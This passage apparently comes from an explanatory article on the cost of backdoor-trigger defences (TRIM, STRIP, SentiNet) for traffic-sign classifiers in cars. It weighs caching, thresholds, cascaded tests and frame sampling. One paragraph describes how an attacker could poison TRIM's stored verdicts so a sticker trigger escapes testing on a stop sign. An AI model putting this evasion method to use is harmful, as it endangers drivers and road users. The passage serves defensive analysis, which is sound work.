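After 1,000 ImageNet-10 pictures, about 14 of 51 regions remain. With the fast components, this would reduce the 4 seconds to just under 2. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attribute the slower progress on ImageNet-10 to its more varied pictures. Progress might be faster or slower with a car's camera, because successive frames repeat the same objects but a new street introduces new ones.

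The similarity threshold has to be high. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.80 saved half a second out of 7.39, but clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 24.9%. Ignoring small regions saved far more time. Raising the minimum size from 64 to 128 pixels cut the time from 7.19 to 2.14 seconds and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. It is unclear why this helped so much, since the number of regions fell only from 52 to 49. The trigger in that test covered 576 pixels, which is above the new minimum, but a trigger of 10×10 pixels would fall below it.

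Stored verdicts also create a security problem, because TRIM's verdict on a region depends on the picture around it. Suppose the backdoor's target class is "speed limit", and an attacker first puts the sticker on a real speed-limit sign. The classifier outputs "speed limit" with or without the sticker, so TRIM stores the sticker as harmless. When the same sticker later appears on a stop sign, TRIM finds the match and, under the published rule, skips the test. Retesting a random share of the matches would limit this risk but lose some of the time saved. Storing only "trigger" verdicts would also limit it, but most of the savings presumably come from skipping tests on harmless regions.

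### Checking fewer pictures

A defender can also run an expensive test on only some pictures. One way is to put a cheap test first. If the cheap test takes $t_1$ seconds and passes a share $a$ of the pictures on to a test that takes $t_2$, the average time is

$$t_1 + a\,t_2$$

If the first test flags 1% of clean pictures, as STRIP did on handwritten digits, and the second takes SentiNet's projected 2.5 seconds, the second test adds an average of only 25 milliseconds per clean picture. However, the second test can't catch triggers that the first one misses, and checking a flagged picture still takes 2.5 seconds. The car needs a safe way to behave during that time, such as slowing down gently.

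Another way is to check only a sample of the frames. If a processor needs 2.5 seconds per frame and the camera takes ten frames a second, it can check one frame in 25. A sign that stays in view for three seconds would then be checked once, or at most twice, and the result may arrive after the car has passed the sign, too late to protect that car.

Checking a sample of a car's pictures after a drive can expose the backdoor. An hour of driving produces 36,000 pictures. SentiNet would take 25 hours to check them all, but only one hour to check one in 25. The carmaker could do this overnight with pictures from many cars. Because the same sticker works wherever the attacker puts it, one confirmed trigger from any car is enough reason to withdraw the network from all of them.
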